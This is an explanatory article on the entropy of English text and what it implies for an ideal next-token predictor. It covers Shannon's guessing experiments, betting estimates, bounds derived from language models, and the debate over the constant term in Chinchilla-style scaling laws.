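# What the irreducible entropy of human text implies about an ideal text predictor

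## What is the entropy of text, and what would an ideal predictor do?

Human text is partly predictable. A reader can be almost certain of the word that follows "the United States of" but can only guess the one that follows "her favourite colour is". A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Writers make choices that the preceding words do not determine, so even the best possible model would have some average error. Information theorists call this remaining error the entropy of the text, and machine-learning researchers call it the irreducible loss, or the floor. The level of the floor, and what a program would need to reach it, affect how much can be achieved by training machines to predict text.

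Language models work on tokens, pieces of text that may be as short as one character or as long as a word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English. During training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token. The training procedure compares these with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which has learned from text only by predicting it (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Further training, called post-training, turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions and gives the kind of answer people prefer.

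### Scoring a prediction

The usual measure of a predictor's error is log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the token that actually came next. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits. A probability of 1 then gives a loss of zero, one half gives 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, and a probability of zero gives an infinite loss. Most machine-learning software uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

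The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so taking the logarithm lets us add up the losses of the tokens. The total is also a file size, because a code that gives short strings to likely continuations can store a document in about as many bits as the model's total log loss on it. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) scores language models as if they were compression programs.

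Suppose that, of all writers who get as far as "She poured herself a cup of", 50 per cent continue with "tea", 30 per cent with "coffee" and 20 per cent with "cocoa". Predictor A assigns exactly these probabilities. Predictor B also ranks "tea" first but assigns it far too high a probability.

| Next word | True probability (and A's) | A's loss if it comes | B's probability | B's loss if it comes |
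|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 0.9 | 0.15 bits |
| coffee | 0.3 | 1.74 bits | 0.05 | 4.32 bits |
| cocoa | 0.2 | 2.32 bits | 0.05 | 4.32 bits |
| Average | | 1.49 bits | | 2.24 bits |

The averages weight each loss by how often the word actually occurs. For A that is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 1.49 bits. B's loss is slightly lower than A's when the word is "tea" and much higher the other half of the time. B even does worse than a predictor that gives each of the three words one third, whose loss is 1.58 bits whichever word comes next. Yet A and B have the same best guess and are right equally often, so counting correct guesses would not reveal any difference between them.

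### The floor under the loss

A's 1.49 bits are no defect of A. They are the entropy of the choice itself, a quantity that the engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon defined in the founding paper of information theory, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Write p(w) for the true probability of the word w. The entropy is

H(p) = Σ p(w) log 1/p(w),

where the sum runs over all the words that could come. It is zero only when one word is certain, and for a given number of words it is highest when all are equally likely.

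No predictor can get below it. Write q(w) for the probability that a predictor gives to w. Its average loss is

L(q) = Σ p(w) log 1/q(w).

Now 1/q is the same as 1/p times p/q, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

L(q) = Σ p(w) log 1/p(w) + Σ p(w) log p(w)/q(w) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The entropy H(p) does not depend on q, so changing the predictor cannot change it. The other term, D(p‖q), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra bits that result from using the wrong probabilities. For B it is 2.24 − 1.49 = 0.75 bits.

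The divergence is never negative. The proof needs only the fact that ln x is never larger than x − 1, and equals it only at x = 1. Put q/p in the place of x, and sum over the words that can really occur:

−D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0.

D is zero exactly when q/p equals 1 for each of those words, meaning that the predicted probabilities are the true ones. A predictor therefore cannot gain on average by raising or lowering its probabilities from their true values.

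The probabilities in a real text differ at each position, so we average over all positions. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) writes out the result for language models, and it has the same form as before. A model's expected loss equals the entropy of the next token given its context, plus the average divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones. The entropy is the floor, and the average divergence is the reducible loss. An ideal predictor gives every possible continuation its true conditional probability, so its reducible loss is zero.

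An ideal predictor would still often be wrong. After "a cup of" it would put "tea" first and be wrong half the time, and it would never improve on that. Shannon used the phrase "ideal predictor" in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) for a machine or person that guesses letters in order of their conditional probability, and such a guesser still needs second and third tries. If a novelist could plausibly have given a new character any of two hundred names, the ideal predictor spreads its probability over the two hundred. Its uncertainty is the right size at each place, close to nothing after "the United States of" and large before the character's name.

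A model's total loss does not show how much of it is irreducible. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, attribute the entropy to the many choices open to a human writer, and the rest of the loss to a model's misunderstandings. Their example is a test sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. People have no doubt that "they" are the councilmen, so the entropy is zero on the question of who feared violence. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators loses one bit there, all of it reducible. A model that splits its probability evenly over the result of a fair coin toss in a story also loses one bit, but none of it is reducible. Because both bits count equally toward the total, nobody can work out the reducible loss from the corpus and the model's score,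 as Arora and Goyal point out. The entropy must be estimated separately, either from human readers or from the constant that fitted curves of model loss approach.

We can't measure the "true" probability of "tea" by counting, because nobody writes the same sentence a thousand times under the same conditions. Arora and Goyal assume that human writers collectively have such probabilities. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that no probability, even a die's, exists independently of what the forecaster takes into account. Casinos treat roulette outcomes as equally likely, but Edward Thorp and Shannon built a device for predicting the wheel and used it successfully in the 1960s. The identity still holds under Höltgen's view, because it is true for any distribution used as p. But the floor is then always relative to some stated information,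 which for a language model is normally the preceding text.

### Calibration without knowledge

An ideal predictor is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often events happen. In Höltgen's illustration, roughly 60 of every 100 events with a forecast of 0.6 occur. But some very poor predictors are calibrated too. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but useless. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) uses such a forecaster to explain why statisticians also ask for refinement, which is roughly the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

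The counterpart in language is a predictor that ignores context and always uses overall word frequencies as its probabilities. "The" makes up about 7 per cent of the words in English, so this predictor gives "the" a probability of 7 per cent everywhere, even straight after another "the". That probability still matches how often "the" appears over the whole text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses the same case, with tokens instead of words, to show that a predictor can be fully calibrated while using no information from the context.

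We can measure that ignorance for a toy source from Shannon's 1948 paper, which emits three letters. After an *a* comes *b* with probability one third or *c* with probability two thirds, and after a *b* or a *c* the next letter is always *a*, so the source might produce *abacacacabac*. Overall, half the letters are *a*, a sixth are *b* and a third are *c*. A predictor that gives these frequencies at every step is calibrated, and its average loss is 1.46 bits per letter. A second predictor uses the previous letter and the true probabilities. Its loss is zero after a *b* or a *c* and averages 0.92 bits after an *a*, for an overall average of 0.46 bits per letter, the lowest possible for this source. The first predictor loses exactly one bit more per letter because it ignores the previous letter, which determines whether the next one is an *a*.

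The same accounting works in general. For a calibrated model, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive that the reducible loss equals the information about the next token that is in the context but not in the model's predictions. If the model is not calibrated, its reducible loss also includes a penalty for the mismatch between its probabilities and the observed frequencies. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) establishes this kind of split for every strictly proper score, meaning one whose expected value is best only when the prediction matches the true probabilities. Log loss is strictly proper, by the proof above.

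Poor calibration seems to add little to the loss of base models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training to minimise loss should remove miscalibration that a simple adjustment could fix. For example, a model that is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but gets only 60 per cent of them right could lower its loss by reducing its confidence on all of them. Missing knowledge can't be fixed so simply. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated the probabilities of 45 openly available models, the log loss on held-out text fell by less than 0.34 per cent, and in their own character-level models the gain was under 1 per cent of the estimated reducible loss. Recalibration detects only the miscalibration that the chosen adjustment can repair, but these results suggest that the gap between base models' loss and the entropy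 floor comes almost entirely from information the models fail to use. Post-training can undo this good calibration. In the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, instruction tuning by reinforcement learning systematically broke the match between a model's confidence in an answer and its accuracy.

We also can't infer the entropy floor from a model's own confidence. A calibrated model's average uncertainty equals its loss, no matter how far that loss is above the floor. In Shannon's toy source, the frequency predictor has 1.46 bits of uncertainty at every step and an average loss of 1.46 bits, although the source's entropy is only 0.46 bits per step.

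### From one position to a whole text

English needs far more context than the toy source, where one letter is enough, so Shannon defined the entropy of a running text as a limit. Let F(N) be the average uncertainty about a letter given the N − 1 letters before it. Extra context can never raise this average, and it cannot drop below zero, so F(N) approaches a limit as N grows. This limit is the entropy rate, the uncertainty per letter that remains when all the preceding text is known. In the toy source, F(1) is 1.46 bits and every later term is 0.46. For literary English, Shannon later estimated about one bit per letter.

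The definition assumes a source whose statistics stay the same, which is only roughly true of human writing. It also implies that a model with a short memory has a higher floor, because a program that sees only the last N − 1 letters can do no better than F(N).

Papers on language models usually state the loss in nats per token, and a figure in that unit depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts the text into tokens. Longer tokens contain more text and so carry more uncertainty each. In *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest for compact language models, a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens packs about 2.4 bytes of text into each token, and one with 8,192 tokens about 3.7. A loss of 2 nats per token would mean 1.20 bits per byte with the small vocabulary and 0.78 with the large one. To compare the two, one has to divide by something that belongs to the text:

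bits per character = nats per token ÷ (0.693 × characters per token),

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Take a text of 1,000 tokens with 4.5 characters to the token, and a model that loses 2 nats per token on it. The total loss is 2,000 nats, or 2,885 bits. Spread over 4,500 characters, that is 0.64 bits per character. Going the other way, 1 bit per character corresponds to 3.12 nats per token, and a hundredth of a bit per character to about 0.03 nats per token.

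For plain English, bits per character and bits per byte are nearly the same, because the standard encoding stores an unaccented letter in one byte. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) notes that several published results on enwik8, a widely used sample of Wikipedia, are labelled "bits per character" but are actually in bits per byte. Tan and colleagues instead give the loss as a percentage of the original file size. Since a byte is eight bits, a compression rate of 10 per cent is 0.8 bits per byte.

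## How unpredictable is English?

Frequency tables are only a first step towards estimating the entropy rate of English. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.70 bits. Shannon calculated that letter frequencies reduce this to 4.14 bits, the frequencies of letter pairs to 3.56 and those of triples to about 3.3, and he extrapolated to roughly 2.3 bits for strings of eight letters. Nobody could compile tables for much longer strings, because the number of possible strings grows 26-fold with each added letter. But English speakers know a great deal about which letters follow which without having counted them, and Shannon's 1951 experiment used that knowledge by asking people to guess the next letter.

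### Shannon's guessing game

The subject reads the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and guesses the next character, one of the 26 letters or a space, until the guess is right. The experimenter records the number of guesses, and they go on to the next character. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject got 79 right on the first guess and 8 on the second, and needed more than five guesses only eight times. Mistakes came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

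The list of guess counts contains all the information in the passage. Shannon imagined an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Someone with only the list could ask the twin to guess each character, stop the twin after the listed number of guesses, and recover the text. The guess counts therefore have the same entropy as the text, and they are easier to analyse because most of them are 1.

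Write q(i) for the share of characters that take i guesses, and F for the average uncertainty about the next character. Shannon proved that, for an ideal predictor,

Σ i [q(i) − q(i+1)] log i ≤ F ≤ Σ q(i) log 1/q(i).

Guess counts give a range for the entropy and not a single figure, because texts with different entropies can produce the same counts. Suppose a guesser needs one guess for 80 per cent of characters and two for the other 20 per cent. In one text that fits these counts, every character is a choice between a letter with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, so the entropy is 0.72 bits per character. In another text, 60 per cent of characters are certain and the other 40 per cent are an even choice between two letters. The guesser would again be right first time in 80 per cent of cases, but the entropy is only 0.4 bits per character. The two formulas give these values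 as the ends of the range.

For the main experiment, Shannon used a hundred 15-letter passages from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. He also ran a similar test in which the subject knew the preceding 100 letters. The subject could consult frequency tables and a dictionary. The first two rows below come from frequency tables, and the others come from the subject's guesses.

| Letters already known | Right at first guess | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
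|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 51% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 67% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The much-quoted range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character comes from the last row, which is based on 100 guesses. Knowing more letters cannot make the next one harder to predict, so the fall in accuracy between 9 and 14 known letters must be sampling noise. Shannon smoothed the counts before applying the formulas, which affects the bounds. Matt Mahoney gets 0.65 and 1.24 bits from the raw counts in the last row, and 0.68 and 1.43 after smoothing them differently.

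The lower bound is also less secure than the upper one. The upper bound holds for any guesser, but Shannon proved the lower bound only for one who always guesses in order of true probability. A person who guesses in a worse order needs more guesses, which raises the formula's result, possibly above the real entropy. Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the formula's result for an ideal guesser is far enough below the real entropy to more than offset this, but he did not prove it.

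### Betting on the next letter

A guess count does not show how sure the guesser was, so two quite different texts can produce the same counts. Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, asked their subjects to bet instead. A subject starts with a capital of 1 and divides it among the 27 characters in any proportions. The stake on the character that comes next pays 27 for 1, and the subject loses the rest. A subject who put a fraction b on the right character multiplies their capital by 27b, then divides all of it again to bet on the following character.

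After n characters the capital S is 27 multiplied by itself n times, times the product of all the winning fractions. Taking logarithms gives

average log loss = log 27 − (1/n) log S,

with the bets serving as probabilities. A subject who always spreads the money evenly neither gains nor loses, and scores log 27, or 4.75 bits. One with a loss of 1.25 bits would multiply the capital about elevenfold with each letter. Since nothing beats the true probabilities on average, subjects who want to get rich should bet what they believe.

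Twelve people bet on 75 characters of *Jefferson the Virginian*. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) lists the twelve individual results as 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Dębowski (2018) notes that the often-quoted 1.25 is the figure for the gamblers as a committee, which did better than its best member. Two more people bet on 220 characters of a psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30. These figures agree well with Shannon's upper bound, but the main sample was short, at about one line of print.

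Ren and colleagues recruited a much larger sample, 683 people, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They tried the betting game first, but most subjects gave up before the end, so they used Shannon's guessing game instead. Their subjects made 172,954 predictions on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, nearly 2,000 for each context length up to 70 characters. The share of correct first guesses rose from under 20 per cent with no context to nearly 80 per cent with 100 characters. This supports Shannon's result over that of a 1998 experiment, which found no gain beyond 32 characters.

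The lowest upper bound that Ren and colleagues measured directly was 1.41 bits per character. When they drew sets of 100 game records from their data, the estimates ranged from about 1.12 to 1.47 and were too low on average, because a small sample misses many of the rare surprises that add to the entropy. Shannon's 1.3 may therefore overstate how well his subject (his wife, according to Ren and colleagues) could predict.

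Ren and colleagues based their final figure, 1.22 bits, on the 1,000 best game records, extrapolated to unlimited context. They had a sound reason to select records, since entropy concerns the best possible prediction and many online subjects may have been careless. But they ranked the records by the same guesses they used for the estimate, so they also selected for luck and easy sentences. The 1.41 figure is safer for that reason, and also because they could not stop subjects from looking up the sentences.

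### Upper bounds from language models

A program can take the place of the gambler. Its average log loss is also an upper bound on the entropy, and a better model gives a tighter bound. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) trained a model on 583 million words of newspapers, encyclopedias, office letters and parliamentary debates to predict each word from the two before it. Its loss was 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of about six million characters of American prose. That is higher than the human figures, but the task was harder because there were 95 printable characters to choose from instead of 27. Brown and colleagues called predicting from two words "almost moronic" as linguistics, and expected others to improve on it.

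They also required that whoever builds the model not know the test text. Otherwise, someone could write a program that gives that text a probability of 1 and every other text 0, and its loss of zero would not measure how unpredictable English is. Brown and colleagues pointed out that even giving the model the set of characters that occur in the test text would have noticeably lowered their figure.

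This condition is hard to meet with models that learn from a large part of the internet. In *LLMZip*, Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) used Meta's LLaMA-7B to predict a section of text8, a sample of Wikipedia reduced to lower-case letters and spaces. The model's loss was 0.709 bits per character, against about 1.2 for the best conventional compression program they could find. But LLaMA's training data seem to have included Wikipedia, and the researchers said their result was probably optimistic. On a book that Project Gutenberg released after the model came out, the loss was about 0.85.

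The difference of 0.14 bits does not isolate the effect of contamination, because an encyclopedia and a book also differ in how predictable they are. The book may not have been new to the model either, since Project Gutenberg mostly republishes old works that may already have been online. On the other hand, LLaMA learned from text with capitals and punctuation, so removing them probably made its task harder and raised the estimate. Even with these flaws, 0.85 bits is well below anything that human subjects have achieved.

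### People against models

Those human figures come from different texts and rules, so they do not prove that models predict better than people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared the two directly. Sixty people went through random web pages one token at a time, guessing the most likely next token before seeing the correct one. They got 29 per cent of 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, got 56 per cent right on the same data, and a model with about a thousandth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat every participant. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which takes about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

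Shannon's subject guessed letters correctly 80 per cent of the time. Guessing tokens is harder, because most letters fall in the middle of a word the reader has already recognised, while a token nearly always starts a new word. Tokens may also have put people at a disadvantage because they sometimes split words in unfamiliar places. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably, although the models stayed ahead.

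Counting correct guesses does not measure log loss, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. So Shlegeris and colleagues devised a second game. The player sees a piece of text and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one a small model proposed, and states how likely each is to be right. Because the probabilities of all tokens must add up to 1, we could work out the probability a player gives the real token if we knew how probable they found every other token relative to it. A sample of these comparisons lets us estimate that probability. In 1,640 comparisons by 54 players, people again did worse than small models such as GPT-2-large.

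This estimate is rough because it covers only 120 positions in the text and assumes that all players share the same beliefs and bet rationally. When tested on two models whose loss was known, the method understated the loss by up to half a bit per token. But an error in that direction makes the human players look better than they are, and the gap between people and models was much larger than half a bit.

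People are poor at predicting text, even though people write it. The entropy of English depends on how much writers' choices vary, and a reader guessing those choices has a reducible loss, just as a model does. The reader knows only some of the facts and phrases that other people use, and has never practised giving exact probabilities. Cover and King's committee beat its best member because each gambler lacked some knowledge that the others had.

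Oh and Linzen (2026) attribute the models' lead to memory in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model is therefore much more likely than the average reader to know that "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" leads to "Tupelo". It also has access to every earlier word in its context, so it can predict the return of a minor character in a Russian novel whom a reader has forgotten. Reading speeds give further evidence. People read predictable words faster, and for years better language models matched human reading times more closely. Since around 2022, better models have matched them less closely, and the best now predict text much better than readers do.

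Human scores are thus also upper bounds on the entropy of English. A lower estimate has to come from another method, such as extrapolating the losses of ever larger models to a limit or using longer contexts.

### What happens with more context

Shannon stopped at 100 letters of preceding text, about a sentence and a half. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) went about a hundred times further in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. They used three published models (OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B) and a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they trained themselves on a smaller scale. For each model, they took 30,000 long documents from C4, a large public collection of web pages, and averaged the log loss at each distance from the start to get a curve of loss against the amount of preceding text.

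At 100 characters the losses lay within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the length of a short magazine article, and showed no sign of levelling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, the losses of three of the four models matched almost perfectly. The home-made model did somewhat worse, but its curve had the same shape. About half of the decline came from a general reduction in uncertainty, and the rest from a growing share of tokens that the models could predict almost with certainty, given enough of the document.

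The loss also depends on the kind of text. It kept falling on English Wikipedia, as it did on the web pages. Poetry had a much higher loss at every length, and its curve seemed to reach a real plateau. But the poetry test went only to 2,048 tokens (about 8,000 characters), half as many tokens as the other two tests. Scheibner and colleagues also say that the differences between genres may come from the models' training data rather than the texts themselves.

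Training data could affect the main result too. The models may well have been trained on some of the C4 web pages, and a model needs some context to recognise a page it has memorised, so memorisation alone could make the loss fall as the context grows. Repeated menus and notices within long web pages could have the same effect. One check avoids the memorisation problem because it uses no model. It measures how much one character reveals about another at a given distance, by counting how often each pair of characters occurs at that distance. In C4 this information falls steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters, but a tiny amount remains at distances of thousands of characters. The pages themselves therefore contain long-range structure, although the check cannot show how much of the fall in loss this structure explains.

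### Could the entropy rate be zero?

If the loss keeps falling with more context, it may approach zero. The German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg proposed this in 1990 after replotting Shannon's data. Shannon thought the data approached a plateau near 100 letters, but Hilberg argued that they fit a curve that falls toward zero as 1/√N, where N is the number of letters of context.

Even with an entropy rate of zero, English would not be fully predictable. Under Hilberg's rule, each new letter always adds some information, but less and less of it, so the total grows only as the square root of the text's length. A text four times as long would hold twice as much. But if writers keep adding new names, figures and events at a steady rate, however slow, the entropy rate is above zero.

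The main evidence against Hilberg comes from Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016), in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language*. They compressed 20 collections of text in six languages, the largest 7.8 gigabytes, and recorded how the bits per character fell as the program read more. The extrapolated limit for English was 1.13 bits per character. The estimate hardly changed after about a billion characters, and at the largest sizes the curves bent slightly upwards, away from zero. They concluded that a zero rate is highly unlikely, though not impossible.

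But their compression program works with strings of at most 32 characters, so it cannot use the long-range structure on which Hilberg's conjecture depends. They found that shuffling the sentences of the *Wall Street Journal* made almost no difference to the result on large samples. The program's estimate would therefore level off above zero even if the true rate were zero. The extrapolation also depends on the choice of curve. An older formula gives 1.30 bits for English and their better-fitting one gives 1.13, while LLaMA's 0.85 on the Gutenberg book is lower than both.

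The newer results are more compatible with Hilberg's limit of zero. Scheibner and colleagues consider their curves consistent with it, and Ren and colleagues could not rule it out from their human data. Scheibner and colleagues also examine an alternative in which the loss falls only because a longer text reveals more about its topic or style. The curve would then level off once the model had identified these, but for some of the collections this would have to happen below half a bit per character. However, the measured loss falls much more slowly than Hilberg's rule predicts, which would take a loss of 1 bit at 100 characters down to 0.1 bits at 10,000.

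No experiment of this kind can settle the question, because every measured loss is an upper bound on the entropy at a finite context length. A curve may level off because the model has reached its own limit, and a curve that is still falling may level off later. The answer makes little practical difference to a model with a fixed context length, because its lowest possible loss is above zero even under Hilberg's rule.

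### Deriving one bit from the structure of meaning

The measurements so far don't explain why English carries about one bit per character instead of two bits or half a bit. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, try to derive the number from how texts are organised. A story has a few main parts, each part has a few episodes, and so on down to single words. They represent this as a tree in which every chunk splits into at most K smaller chunks until only single tokens remain.

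Their mathematical model splits text at random. It places K − 1 dividers among the n tokens of a chunk, with every arrangement equally likely, then splits each piece the same way. The entropy of the resulting trees grows in proportion to the length of the text, at a rate that depends only on K. For K = 4, which they associate with the number of ideas a reader can keep in mind at once, the rate is about 2.5 nats per token. At four characters per token, that is 0.9 bits per character.

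They then compared this with real texts. A language model's loss on 925 stories from the online forum Reddit was 2.56 nats per token. When they had language models divide the stories into meaningful chunks, K = 4 fitted the chunk sizes best. The best-fitting K was 2 for AI-written children's stories, 3 for children's stories by people and 6 for modern poetry, and the measured losses rose in the same order.

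The match across four kinds of text is striking, but the trees cannot fully explain the entropy. A tree records where a text divides and contains none of its words. If the trees of real stories accounted for 2.5 of the 2.56 nats, anyone who knew only the sizes of the chunks could work out nearly every word, which is impossible. Real trees must therefore have much less entropy than random ones, probably because grammar restricts how short phrases can divide. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy is sensitive to how the smallest chunks split, and that their theory leaves out word choice, syntax and knowledge of the world. Their results suggest that texts with more complex structure are harder to predict. They are weaker evidence that this structure fixes the entropy of English at one bit.

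## What does the constant in a scaling law measure?

To estimate the floor itself, not just an upper bound on it, researchers train models of many sizes, fit a curve to their losses, and extend the curve to find the level it approaches. The fitted formula is a scaling law, and the level is its constant term, E. Many papers treat E as the entropy of human text, but different fits to the same training runs give values of E far enough apart to halve the estimate of what a model still has to learn.

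### The formula, term by term

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, better known as the Chinchilla paper, after the model it introduced. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They then fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

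where L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters stand for numbers that they chose to bring the predicted losses as close as possible to the observed ones.

The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, which would remain even with unlimited training text. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E. Hoffmann and colleagues describe E as the loss of an ideal generative process and write that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it the same way.

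The exponents α and β determine how quickly the terms in N and D shrink as N and D grow. With an exponent of 0.35, which is typical of these fits, a term halves when N or D grows about sevenfold. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so halving both terms takes about 50 times as much compute.

### Where the reading comes from

The idea that the constant estimates an entropy is older than the Chinchilla formula. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted losses on images, video, mathematics problems and text with a simpler curve,

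L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α,

where x is the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computing. They proposed that the two terms correspond to the two parts of a model's expected loss. The constant L∞ estimates the entropy, and the shrinking term estimates the divergence from the true probabilities.

Treating L∞ as the entropy of the data assumes, as Henighan and colleagues state, that a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) can match the data's true distribution exactly, given unlimited data and then unlimited size and computing power. If transformers of every size make some error that never shrinks, the curve levels off above the entropy, and L∞ includes that error.

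Their results for very small images best support the idea. An image of 8 by 8 pixels makes 192 tokens. Fitting the loss against model size gives a constant of 3.12 nats per token, and fitting it against compute gives 3.13. At a billion parameters, the fitted curve is only about 0.02 nats per token above its constant, or about 4 nats out of roughly 600 for a whole image, so estimating the constant requires little extrapolation. The two methods agree less well on mathematics problems, where they give 0.28 and 0.14, possibly because of one of the training settings.

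Henighan and colleagues reported no constant for language. They described the losses of the GPT-3 models with a pure power law, (N/1.47×10¹⁴)^−0.070, which falls to zero as N grows. They wrote that they could not yet meaningfully estimate the entropy of natural language, even from the largest language models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues fit a constant using models with less than a tenth of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

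### How much is left for a 70-billion-parameter model?

The Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the original fitted values, the formula gives

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849 = 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.92 nats per token.

About 0.23 nats of this is reducible, or 12 per cent of the predicted loss. (The main text of the paper rounds β to 0.28, which would raise the last term from 0.142 to 0.163.)

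Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered the results of 240 runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01. Their best fit has E = 1.8172, with a standard error of 0.03. Under this fit, limited size adds 0.081 nats to the same model's loss and limited data adds 0.075, about 0.16 in total.

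Two problems with the original fit favor the replication. The fitting program stopped before reaching the best values because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed. The original values also imply that the best use of computing is to train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit and the paper's two other methods give about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself.

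But the replication did not settle the value of E. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to 217 of the Chinchilla runs in several ways, varying whether the program compared losses or their logarithms and how much weight it gave to outliers. The table applies each set of fitted values to the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Fit | E | Left by limited size | Left by limited data | Total reducible | Predicted loss |
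|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.23 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 1.97 |
| Czech and colleagues, outliers count less | 1.827 | 0.100 | 0.054 | 0.15 | 1.98 |
| Czech and colleagues, logarithms of losses | 1.893 | 0.079 | 0.043 | 0.12 | 2.01 |
| Czech and colleagues, least squares | 1.905 | 0.080 | 0.038 | 0.12 | 2.02 |

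From the top row to the bottom, E rises by about an eighth and the reducible loss falls by half. The part of that loss due to limited model size hardly changes, while the part due to limited data falls from 0.14 to 0.04 nats. So the fits differ mainly in their estimates of how much the model would gain from more text.

The predicted loss also changes, because every row is an extrapolation. Chinchilla is more than four times as large as any model in the original experiments, and training it took almost 600 times as much compute as the largest runs that Czech and colleagues included. Even within the replication, two standard errors of E are 0.06 nats, more than a third of the remaining 0.16 nats.

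### Similar fits, different limits

A scaling curve with a lower constant and a slowly falling term looks much like one with a higher constant and a quickly falling term. For example, as model size x runs from 1 to 100, the curves 1.70 + x^−0.30 and 1.75 + 0.95x^−0.337 stay within 0.015 of each other, which is not much more than the error in reading a single dot off the Chinchilla chart. At x = 100, the first curve is 0.25 above its constant and the second is 0.20 above its own. The first curve falls below 1.75 when x reaches about 22,000, while the second stays above 1.75 however large x gets.

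In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found two curves that fit a synthetic set of runs with an error within 1 per cent of the lowest possible. At 300 times the largest training run, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they predicted would be needed to reach the same loss.

They also examined four published sets of runs, including those for Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3. For each set they looked for curves that fit the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. The predictions of these curves differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure missed the best fit, with a fitting error 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. A better search would narrow the range, but the synthetic case shows that a near-perfect fit can still leave a lot of ambiguity.

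These factors make the disagreement look bigger than it is in terms of loss, because where a curve is nearly flat, a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute. But an estimate of E depends on this flat part of the curve, which lies beyond the data.

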